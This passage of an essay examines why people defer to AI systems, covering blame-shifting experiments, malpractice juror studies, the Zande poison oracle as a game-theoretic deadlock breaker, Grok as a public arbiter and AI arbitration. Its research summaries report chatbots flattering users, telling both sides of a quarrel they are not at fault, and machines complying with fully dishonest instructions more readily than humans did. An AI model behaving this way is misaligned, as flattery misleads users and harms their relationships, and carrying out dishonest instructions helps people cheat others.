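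These results are more consistent with those of Leib and colleagues than they seem. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one and did not include an employee who worked alone. If such an employee would have received nearly all the responsibility, working with the AI system still reduced the human's share considerably. Both sets of experiments suggest that people assign some responsibility to a machine, but less than to a person in the same position. The difference was much larger in the bank, perhaps because a teammate shares the work while an adviser only comments on it.

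Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see AI as having little autonomy because it works within limits that others set. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their earlier answer. The researchers also did not register their plans in advance. Participants risked nothing by accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan, and a real employee facing dismissal might be less willing to do so.

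People may also blame themselves more when they have consulted a machine. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant who had sought help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst on a report that then disappointed a client. Where colleagues or managers normally asked the analyst, regret averaged about 4.3 out of 5 after using AI and 3.2 after asking the analyst. Where they normally used AI, the gap shrank from 1.1 points to about 0.7. Participants blamed technology less than people, so the consultant who had used AI had more to regret. An employee can therefore expect AI to protect her better from self-blame when those around her normally use it, though even then a senior colleague may protect her more.

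### Doctors who disagree with the system

Malpractice cases offer a more realistic test, because in the United States lay jurors may decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a much higher one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment three years later.

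Both teams mainly compared doctors who accepted a recommendation with doctors who rejected it. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave her patient an unusual treatment, which might itself seem unreasonable. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose better isolates the effect of the AI's support.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
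| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Higher | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Higher | Higher | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Higher | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised ratings of the doctor's decision by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. The benefit seems to have shrunk by about two-thirds, though the later team recruited participants through a different company and worded the question slightly differently. German courts rely on expert witnesses where American ones rely on jurors, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, who rated giving the standard dose on the AI's advice at 6.0 and rejecting that advice at 5.3.

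Hindsight may explain part of the difference. If a doctor rejects advice and the patient gets worse, a juror can easily assume that the advice was right. Real jurors will have the same hindsight, so a doctor still has reason to fear its effect.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 mock jurors two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 per cent when the system had found it.

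Disagreeing with the system therefore hurt the radiologist more than agreeing with it helped her. Suppose these percentages are her chances of losing in court, and that she never changes her mind because of the AI. Having the system then makes her more likely to lose a case over a missed bleed if it flags more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses. She can avoid this added risk by deferring whenever it flags a scan, which gives her a reason to defer once the hospital has the system, but not a reason to want the hospital to buy it.

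Jurors became more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. For example, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the system wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Jurors may have inferred that the bleed was hard to see. Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told the error rate think of AI as magic.

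Blame also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had again correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Her error and her disagreement with the AI were the same in both cases, but the earlier reading gave jurors evidence that she had formed her own opinion. A hospital that wants to protect its doctors can thus pay for a second reading instead of expecting them to defer to the AI. AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, notes that nobody knows whether the second reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

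### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Participants in most of these experiments could assign some responsibility to the machine, but a court cannot, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share of the fault. They gave 199 American mock jurors accounts of accidental harm involving AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. After learning that the AI could not legally be at fault, they divided the fault again.

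Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36 per cent blamed the AI in at least one. Three jurors who read about a leaked manuscript first divided the blame identically, giving 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the company's AI. When they divided it again without the AI, one gave the AI's entire share to the company. Another increased everyone's share in proportion, to 12 per cent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third reduced the company's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

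Jurors had assigned some fault to the AI in 97 of the answers. In 71 of these, some of that fault moved to the victim or the user when jurors divided it again without the AI, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. That count includes jurors who only increased the remaining shares proportionally. In 26 answers, the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share. Some jurors may have just changed their minds, and the study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included. Still, some of the blame that jurors had put on the machine often ended up on someone other than the company responsible for it.

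In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described a similar pattern in real accidents. She compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest worker, who may have had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

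A later death in Arizona shows how hard it is to judge whether a worker has taken too much of the blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had neglected her only task, but Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did nearly everything.

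The same system can therefore protect one person from blame and expose another to it. A manager who buys it can blame the employee who was supposed to catch its errors, which is easiest when the law requires human review. After England's exam grading failed in 2020, the head of Ofqual resigned and the most senior civil servant at the education department lost his job, but the education secretary stayed for another year. The officials bore some responsibility, but they were carrying out the ministers' policy.

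### Cheating through a machine

People may also want protection from their own conscience. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they could instead set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than 20 per cent were honest.

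The study's preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, adds that these effects appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to. The effects were therefore not just the result of dishonest people choosing to use the machine. A likely explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it. The experiments measured cheating but not guilt, so the idea that delegating relieves self-blame remains an inference.

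The relief also doesn't depend on the delegate being a machine. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask AI systems to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The main difference was in compliance. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A manager who hints to an employee that the figures should look better risks a refusal or a witness, and both risks are smaller with a machine.

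### Blaming AI for layoffs

Companies sometimes give AI as the reason for layoffs. This is an attempt to make a choice look like something nobody chose, though it isn't deference, since the companies don't usually mean that an AI system recommended the layoffs. The explanation is also aimed at investors, who may prefer a company that is automating to one that hired too many people or is losing customers.

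In October 2025, Amazon gave two explanations for eliminating about 14,000 office jobs. When Amazon announced the cuts, its head of human resources wrote that AI was transforming business and that the company had to be leaner. Two days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for now, but by culture.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that US employers announce, reported in January 2026 that employers had cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts in 2025. That is under 5 per cent, and it measures only how often employers made that claim. New York State's mass-layoff filings provide a partial check. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers on the filing form whether automation was a cause. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed had said yes.

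The companies that publicly blamed AI were either exaggerating or unwilling to repeat the claim to a regulator, who might ask for details. Their silence to the regulator does not show that nobody lost a job to AI, especially since a company may respond to AI by leaving posts empty. AI systems have also become much more capable since then, so more of these claims may now be true, but there is no good estimate of how many are. A company that falsely blames AI needs an audience that will believe it, as did the Azande who invented consultations.

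### Whether machines should take the blame

Even where the protection works, it may be wrong to seek it. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham define agency laundering as hiding one's moral responsibility by having a technology or process act, and letting this stop others from demanding an account of the results. In one of their examples, schoolteachers in Houston could lose their jobs over scores from a private company's secret formula that they could not check. On this view, a school district may use a formula, even a poor one if it does so in good faith, but it commits the distinctive wrong of agency laundering if it answers a dismissed teacher's questions by pointing to the score.

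The philosopher John Danaher sees a possible benefit in what Rubel, Castro and Pham consider a wrong. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which important values conflict and every option leaves somebody with a legitimate complaint. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will feel guilty whatever she does, and one of the families may hate her for it. People can deny that such choices are tragic, accept the burden of making them, or pass it to someone else. Another person would suffer under that burden too, but a machine would not. Danaher therefore thinks we should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility, though he accepts that delegating to machines has drawbacks and does not recommend it for every hard choice.

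The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Danaher's applies best when nobody deserves blame and the other applies when somebody does. But a machine cannot allocate a ventilator until someone has decided whether it should favour the younger patient, the sicker one or whoever arrived first. Delegation spares the doctor at the bedside by moving the tragic choice to the people who write the rule. That may be an improvement, since they can deliberate in public and away from the patient's family. Delegation becomes agency laundering if they then claim that the machine decided.

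Whether protection from blame is justified also depends on what the blame is for. A judge who releases a hundred low-risk defendants will probably see a few of them reoffend, even if she chose well. It is fair to shield her from blame for those cases, but shielding her when she ignored clear evidence that a defendant was dangerous would remove a reason to read the file. An AI's recommendation gives her the same excuse in both cases unless someone examines what she knew.

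### When the expected protection is real

How much an AI's advice protects a decision-maker from blame depends on the alternative her critics have in mind. If they imagine her making the same choice without advice, a record that a respected system recommended it will probably help her a little. If they think she should have asked an experienced colleague, relying on AI may make her look worse. If she rejected advice that turned out to be right, her critics can point to the better decision in the record.

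A person's role also affects how much she is blamed. Someone who only received the system's advice has a better excuse than someone who bought the system, set its goal or was employed to catch its mistakes. A chief executive may believe that people will blame the algorithm for a policy, but once they know he chose the algorithm, they can blame him for that choice. An operator may wrongly assume that the company will defend her for trusting its product.

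Mistaken expectations can still cause deference, and experience does not always correct them. The dictators in Zurich could learn from one round to the next whether delegating benefited them. But a radiologist may never face a jury, and most malpractice cases settle out of court. She will learn how AI affects her liability mainly from rumours, insurers and a few notorious cases, so she could defer to AI for years in the hope of legal protection that deferring doesn't give her.

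## Breaking deadlocks

A doctor who follows an AI system to avoid blame only needs her critics to respect the system, but an answer settles a quarrel between two people only if both act on it. Leeson's model of the Zande poison oracle explains how a shared answer could get them to do so, even if the answer is no better than a guess.

### Two neighbours who won't apologise

Leeson imagines two equally strong neighbours. One boasts constantly and takes offence when nobody flatters him, while the other rarely compliments anyone and takes offence at boasting. Each thinks the other owes him an apology, and no court will hear a case about hurt feelings.

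Suppose a neighbour who refuses to apologise gets a payoff of 4 if the other apologises, because the quarrel is over and his pride is intact. The one who apologises gets 0. If both apologise, each gets 2. If both refuse, the quarrel gets worse and each gets −4.

| | Second neighbour apologises | Second neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour apologises | 2 each | 0 for the first, 4 for the second |
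| First neighbour refuses | 4 for the first, 0 for the second | −4 each |

Each neighbour wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Since they are alike in every relevant way, they have no basis for deciding who should give way, and Leeson assumes that each chooses unpredictably. In equilibrium, each refuses just often enough that the other expects the same payoff from refusing as from apologising. If the first neighbour refuses with probability *p*, the second expects −4*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 8*p*, from refusing and 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 2*p*, from apologising. These are equal when *p* is 1/3. Both neighbours therefore refuse at once one time in nine, and each expects a payoff of about 1.33.

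Those clashes account for the whole loss. Whenever at least one neighbour apologises, the two payoffs add up to 4, an average of 2 each.

Now suppose the neighbours ask an oracle which of them has a justified grudge, and it favours each of them half the time. The one it finds at fault apologises and the other waits. They never both refuse to apologise, so each has an expected payoff of 2.

Neither neighbour gains by disobeying the oracle if he expects the other to obey. The one it favours gets 4 by waiting for his apology and would get only 2 if he apologised as well. The one at fault gets 0 by apologising and would get −4 by refusing, because the other won't give way. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a stable pattern in which each party follows a shared signal because that is his best choice if the others follow it too.

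The oracle can favour one side, as long as each side wins at least a third of the time. A neighbour who wins with probability *r* expects 4*r*, which is less than the 1.33 he would expect without the oracle if *r* is below 1/3. This limit affects whether people keep using the oracle, but not whether they obey a particular verdict, because a loser who expects the winner to hold out does better to apologise however biased the oracle is.

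Leeson's formulas also imply that an oracle is worth less when a clash would be worse. If each neighbour loses 40 instead of 4 when both refuse, then without an oracle each will refuse only about 5 per cent of the time and expect a payoff of about 1.9. The oracle adds 0.1 to that payoff, compared with 0.67 when the loss is 4. It is most useful for quarrels that are unpleasant but not dangerous, the kind Leeson wanted to explain.

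### Why the second fowl makes the verdict fair

Leeson argues that the poison oracle was close to ideal because it supported each side about half the time. Of 49 fowls that Evans-Pritchard saw take the poison, 22 died. A sample this small is consistent with a true death rate between about 31 and 59 per cent. Leeson thinks the reversed second test helped by throwing out verdicts from bad batches of poison.

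The second test makes the verdict fair whatever the poison's strength. Suppose each fowl dies with probability *k*, independently of the other. In a typical case, a guilty verdict requires the first bird to die and the second to live, which has a probability of *k*(1 − *k*). An innocent verdict requires the reverse, which has the same probability. If the poison kills 90 per cent of fowls, 9 per cent of consultations will end in a guilty verdict, 9 per cent in an innocent one and 82 per cent in no verdict, in which case the men have to come back another day. If it kills half, the figures are 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The mathematician John von Neumann described the same method in 1951 as a way of getting fair results from a biased coin.

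The trick works only if both birds are equally likely to die. If a man could give the first a 60 per cent chance of dying and the second a 40 per cent chance, he would get a guilty verdict 36 per cent of the time and an innocent one 16 per cent of the time. Leeson points out that giving larger fowls more poison would have made their chances more equal. When the Azande skipped the second test, though, the odds depended entirely on the poison.

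The accuser also had the advantage of choosing the names, and if the oracle cleared one neighbour he could go on to the next. With an even chance each time, the oracle was fair to each neighbour, but a family that got verdicts on three names would find at least one witch, and so get an apology, in seven cases out of eight.

### Why a coin would not do

This arithmetic does not require poison. Leeson compares the oracle with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. A coin would also have been much easier to get, because the poison came from a creeper that grew in the Belgian Congo, and British law forbade the Azande whom Evans-Pritchard studied to cross the border to fetch it.

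Leeson answers that people will not let a device decide who is at fault unless they trust it to be right. An apology may also be worth little to the man who receives it if everyone knows a coin toss decided who had to apologize, in which case winning would no longer be worth 4.

Belief also matters when one neighbour can act first. Suppose he loses a coin toss and announces that he will never apologise. The winner now gets 0 if he apologises and −4 if he refuses, so he apologises although he won. Leeson notes that faith in the oracle prevents this. A winner who believes the verdict will hold out for an apology whatever the consequences, and a loser who expects this will give way even if he does not believe the verdict himself. This account is a better fit for the Zande men who complied with verdicts they privately called silly than Leeson's own claim that faith in the oracle was universal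 and nearly perfect.

The model does not show that the Azande used the oracle for this purpose. Nobody measured what an apology or a fight was worth to them. Leeson also assumes that without an oracle they could not have decided who should give way, but Zande neighbours differed in age, wealth and rank. A custom that the younger man always apologises would prevent every clash without an oracle. The young would get 0 each time, but they might have had no choice but to accept it.

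The signal also probably didn't always reach both sides. The men consulted the oracle out of sight, so a neighbour it cleared might never learn that anyone had suspected him. Leeson treats the accuser's return to friendliness as an unspoken apology. It may have felt like one, but the accuser had also simply stopped suspecting his neighbour.

Even so, the model is useful for judging other ways of settling disputes. Both sides have to act on the same answer, or both may be told to stand firm. Neither side should be able to choose the answer, or the other will do better without it. They also need to agree to accept the answer before they see it, because the loser has little reason to agree afterwards.

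### Chatbots that agree with both sides

Two neighbours who each consult a chatbot on their own phone do not share a source, even if they use the same app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested what happens when each side of a conflict tells its own story. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask if they were in the wrong. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, had used such posts to measure how much chatbots flatter their users.

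Klem and Peters took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the person who posted. They gave each chatbot the original post in one conversation and a version from the other party's point of view in another. The chatbot could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault. The table gives the share of conflicts in which each chatbot told both writers they were not at fault, first in the consumer app and then through the API.

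| Chatbot | Consumer app | Programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Chance explains little of this. The researchers put each conflict to an app three times, and in 91 per cent of cases the app either cleared both writers every time or never did. Some of the quarrels may have been nobody's fault, but the chatbots were not allowed to give that answer. Companies have also released newer models since. But whether or not the verdicts are defensible, two people who are each told they are not at fault will both wait for an apology.

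In Leeson's game, this can be worse than having no advice. Suppose that a chatbot clears both neighbours 45 per cent of the time and exactly one of them otherwise. If both follow its advice, each can expect a payoff of about −0.7, compared with 1.33 if they had never asked. If the chatbot is equally likely to clear either man when it clears only one, then when one neighbour is cleared, the other has been cleared too about 62 per cent of the time. Refusing is worthwhile only if the other will refuse less than a third of the time, so a neighbour who understands these odds should ignore a favourable verdict.

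Breaking a deadlock depends on people's willingness to make peace. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on this willingness. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated their own behaviour about a point more justified than those who talked to a version that did not flatter, and their willingness to repair the conflict was about half a point lower.

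A user can get a favourable answer without trying to. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, sent 2,400 requests for relationship advice to two models. What users implied about who was right had more influence than whether they asked a question, made a statement or gave an order, which made no systematic difference. When the researchers followed up with "Are you sure?", the models became more likely to accept the user's premises and take the user's side, though the effect was much smaller for Gemini than for GPT-5 Mini. *SWAY* (2026) similarly found that all six models it tested on moral conflicts agreed with a view more often when the wording pushed them towards it than when it pushed them away.

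The neighbours might do better to write one account together and ask about two people called A and B. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) supports this idea. Seven models judged the same conduct differently when replying to the person responsible than when evaluating it independently, and they were more likely to move from blame to approval than from approval to blame. However, neighbours who can agree on what happened may already have settled much of their quarrel.

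### Asking again, and asking in a different order

Even a neutral question may get inconsistent answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time who should win in hard cases based on real lawsuits. The models sometimes named the other party when asked exactly the same question again. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports even less stable answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of words, which judges often have to decide. When researchers reworded the questions, they got both answers in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios.

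A device can break a deadlock even if its answers are inconsistent, as a coin's are. Inconsistency does harm when one party can ask again in private and report only the answer he likes, as the Zande family could keep trying names. Two parties could prevent this by agreeing on the exact wording and asking once, in front of each other.

People who let an AI settle their dispute would still have to agree on whose argument comes first. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested AI judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Ireland that had divided the human judges. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers warn that a model that cannot weigh competing arguments may decide based on something irrelevant, such as which one came first. Their tests suggest that at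 least some of the models had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones.

The reversed second test would help here. The parties could ask twice, swap the order the second time, and accept the verdict only if the same party wins both times. If a model ignored the arguments and picked whoever came first 90 per cent of the time, each side would win 9 per cent of the time under this rule, as with the strong poison, and the rest would produce no verdict. The rule would not correct a bias towards one type of party, such as landlords over tenants.

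It also would not make the two sides equally persuasive. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the parties at random, so each advocate should have won about half its cases if arguments made no difference. Stronger advocates typically won 58 to 71 per cent of their cases, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent. Human judges also respond to good arguments, as good judges should, but if one party can afford a better AI system to write its case, the other may reasonably think that its opponent has some control over the verdict.

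### Asking Grok who is right

On the social network X, users can bring xAI's chatbot Grok into a public argument by tagging it. Everyone in the thread can see the same reply, which makes Grok closer to a shared oracle than a chatbot that each side consults privately. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 such requests from the spring of 2025. About 80 per cent were replies in existing threads. Nearly 18 per cent asked Grok to verify something, and another 12.5 per cent belonged to a category called debate, which included both questions such as "Who is right?" and requests for arguments to support the user's own side.

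*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined 182,707 threads and found that people often used Grok as an arbiter in heated political arguments. Grok's posts drew about 37 per cent fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation. Its verdicts may have ended some arguments, but users may also have ignored them.

Some evidence suggests that calling in Grok makes disagreement less personal. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that corrected false claims, half of them made through Grok. Within a day, 72 per cent of the direct corrections had attracted a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. Ostensive detachment would predict this, because the person who summons Grok is visibly not the author of its answer. But users chose which method to use, and those who chose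 Grok may have been calmer people in calmer threads. A lack of personal attacks also doesn't mean that anyone gave way.

Overall, Grok's verdicts are split about evenly between true and false. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that users had questioned and Grok had judged either true or false, and found that it judged 51.4 per cent of them true. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, the median guess for this share was also about half. So both the person who posts a claim and the person who doubts it seem to have a good enough chance of winning to satisfy Leeson's condition.

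That average may hide an imbalance between political camps. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that both Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. An accurate bot should do this if those posts are in fact less accurate. But people who expect a bot to rule against them most of the time have little reason to let it settle their disputes, so its accuracy can keep it from settling them by consent when one side is usually wrong and knows it.

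Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated it true and the other false. A person who dislikes one bot's verdict may therefore get the opposite one from the other. The Azande settled such conflicts by treating the king's oracle as final, but X has no comparable rule.

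Consulting several bots at once may not help. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. People relied too heavily on advisers who all agreed, and wide disagreement confused them. However, they were making private predictions, and someone in an argument might find disagreement among the bots convenient.

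Grok's biggest weakness as an arbiter is that the parties seldom agree beforehand to accept its answer. One user summons it, often against the other's wishes, and someone who never agreed to accept the answer loses little by ignoring it. Wack and Warren classed 24.4 per cent of the requests they studied as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted.

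### Arbitration by AI

Commercial arbitration does require agreement. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The lawyer Dominic Sinnott explains that both parties must choose to use it. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

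The system analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award. According to the trade news site Construction Dive, the parties review how it has handled their submissions, and a human arbitrator then checks the draft and issues the final award. The procedure meets the model's three conditions fairly well, because there is one award, neither party writes it, and both accepted the procedure in advance. The parties' review also lets each of them object to a misreading before anyone knows who has won.

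Two firms may use the service, though, because they trust the human arbitrator or the association's reputation, or only because they want a cheaper and faster decision. In those cases they aren't deferring to AI in any strong sense. Courts also generally enforce arbitration awards, which gives the loser a reason to pay that the Zande neighbour lacked. Leeson's theory would have better support if both sides followed an AI opinion that courts could not enforce.

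The service's record cannot yet settle such questions. In the months after the launch, lawyers mostly discussed its design. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) advised parties to manage the risks of such tools, while Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, called the service a bold innovation. No published figures seem to show how often both parties choose the AI arbitrator, how often the human arbitrator changes its draft, or how often losers challenge the result. The opt-in rate would be especially informative. If one party usually proposes the AI arbitrator and the other refuses, they probably disagree about whom it will favour.

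### When landlords follow the same recommendation

A shared signal helps the people who follow it but can hurt everyone else. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords supplied private data about their flats, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In November 2025, it agreed to a proposed settlement that would restrict its use of competing landlords' private data.

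The landlords' situation differs from the neighbours'. Suppose two landlords each earn 10 a month if both charge high rents and 6 if both charge low ones. If only one cuts his rent, he attracts the other's tenants and earns 12, while the other earns 4. In a single month, each landlord earns more by charging a low rent, whatever the other does. A recommendation to charge high rents would therefore not be a correlated equilibrium, because each landlord would gain by disobeying it.

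But landlords set rents repeatedly. If one cuts his rent and the other responds by keeping his own rent low from then on, the first gains 2 in the first month and loses 4 in every later month. High rents can therefore last if each landlord expects the other to notice a cut and respond. They must still agree on which high rent to charge, since one may want to raise rents by 5 per cent and the other by 10. They would risk prosecution if they met to settle this, but they may not need to meet if both follow the same software.

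Higher rents after landlords adopt the software do not prove that this is happening, because the software may be better than a manager at noticing strong demand. An investigator could separate the two explanations by looking for recommendations that would lose a landlord money unless his competitors also followed theirs. Landlords who regularly accept such recommendations are probably relying on one another.

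A settlement can therefore meet the three conditions without being good for the public. Tenants benefit when landlords undercut each other, and they have no say in which software the landlords use. By contrast, hardly anyone else is worse off when two neighbours stop quarrelling.

### Drawing lots openly

An open lottery can also give two sides a single answer that neither controls, without judging which of them is right. In the 2017 election for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates, a recount left David Yancey and Shelly Simonds with 11,608 votes each. State law required officials to break the tie by drawing lots. In January 2018, an official drew Yancey's name from a bowl, which gave the Republicans a majority in the chamber, and Simonds conceded within a week. The two sides had earlier fought in court over whether one disputed ballot should count, and neither would have let a lottery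 decide that question.

Outsiders can also check a lottery more easily than an AI system. In December 1969, US officials drew capsules containing birthdays to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Men born late in the year tended to come up noticeably earlier in the order than chance would predict, apparently because nobody had mixed the capsules properly. Statisticians discovered this from the published results alone, and officials used a better method for the next draw. To find a comparable bias in an AI arbitrator, outsiders would need many of its decisions and some independent way to judge the cases.

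A serious disadvantage of lotteries is that they encourage people to invent claims. If a coin toss decided every dispute over $10,000, a baseless claim would be worth $5,000 on average, and many people would make one. Any oracle that ignores the merits has the same problem, although the Azande had to pay for the poison their oracle used, which may have deterred some baseless claims. An AI arbitrator that usually recognises bad claims would discourage people from making them.

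Institutions can combine assessment with a lottery. The British Academy, which funds research, has experimented with letting reviewers reject weak applications and then drawing lots among those that are good enough. An AI system could do the screening in other fields if it is reasonably accurate. Suppose it scored two applicants for the last subsidised flat at 71 and 70, and rewording a form could reverse their order. The housing office could then draw lots between them.

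## How much of institutional deference these functions explain

A lottery is never more accurate than a guess, so anyone who follows one needs a reason other than accuracy. An AI system may be more accurate than the person using it, which is reason enough to follow it. Social functions are therefore needed to explain only the deference that remains after accounting for accuracy, low cost, legal duty and misplaced trust in machines.

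### When the system is the better judge

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, for which researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The diagnostician, human or AI, chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals information only on request.

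MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

If the system and a physician with references make mistakes independently on the very hard cases, only the system will be right in about 53 of every 100 such cases, and only the physician in about 6. A physician who always preferred her own opinion would therefore lose nearly nine correct diagnoses for each one she saved. She should defer for the sake of accuracy, even if no colleague, patient or lawyer will ever know.

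The physicians in the study worked alone, and Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists or use it on real patients. Microsoft now plans to test the system at a Boston hospital. But the system outperformed the physicians by so much that it could lose much of its advantage there and still be worth following.

If a system is accurate, that doesn't prove a hospital uses it for that reason, just as a bigger catch would not have proved why the Naskapi read bones. But because accuracy is a sufficient reason to use the system, a social theory has little to explain until somebody finds behaviour that accuracy doesn't predict, such as physicians following the system more closely in cases that a lawyer may later read.

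### Low cost, legal duty and trust in machines

An institution may use a system it knows to be less accurate because the system saves money. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year. An officer spends an hour on each, at a cost of $40, and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A program costs almost nothing to run and gets 12 per cent wrong. If each mistake costs the bank $500, the program's 200 extra mistakes cost $100,000 a year, but it saves $400,000 in wages. The bank would keep the program even if it had no need to shift blame or impress anyone. A bank that cared only about cost would switch to any cheaper program that was equally accurate, while one that wanted to look respectable might pay extra for a program its regulator had heard of.

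Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed bank employees who work with such programs. One branch manager said the system did the old work much faster and in larger quantities, but staff did not know the reasons for its decisions. The employees had little power to change those decisions. Two described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and the system gave the employees hardly any way to take this into account. Employees who have to pass on a decision have no choice to make, so the prospect of blame cannot explain why they defer. If deference has a social function in such a bank, it must matter to the people who made the rule that employees defer.

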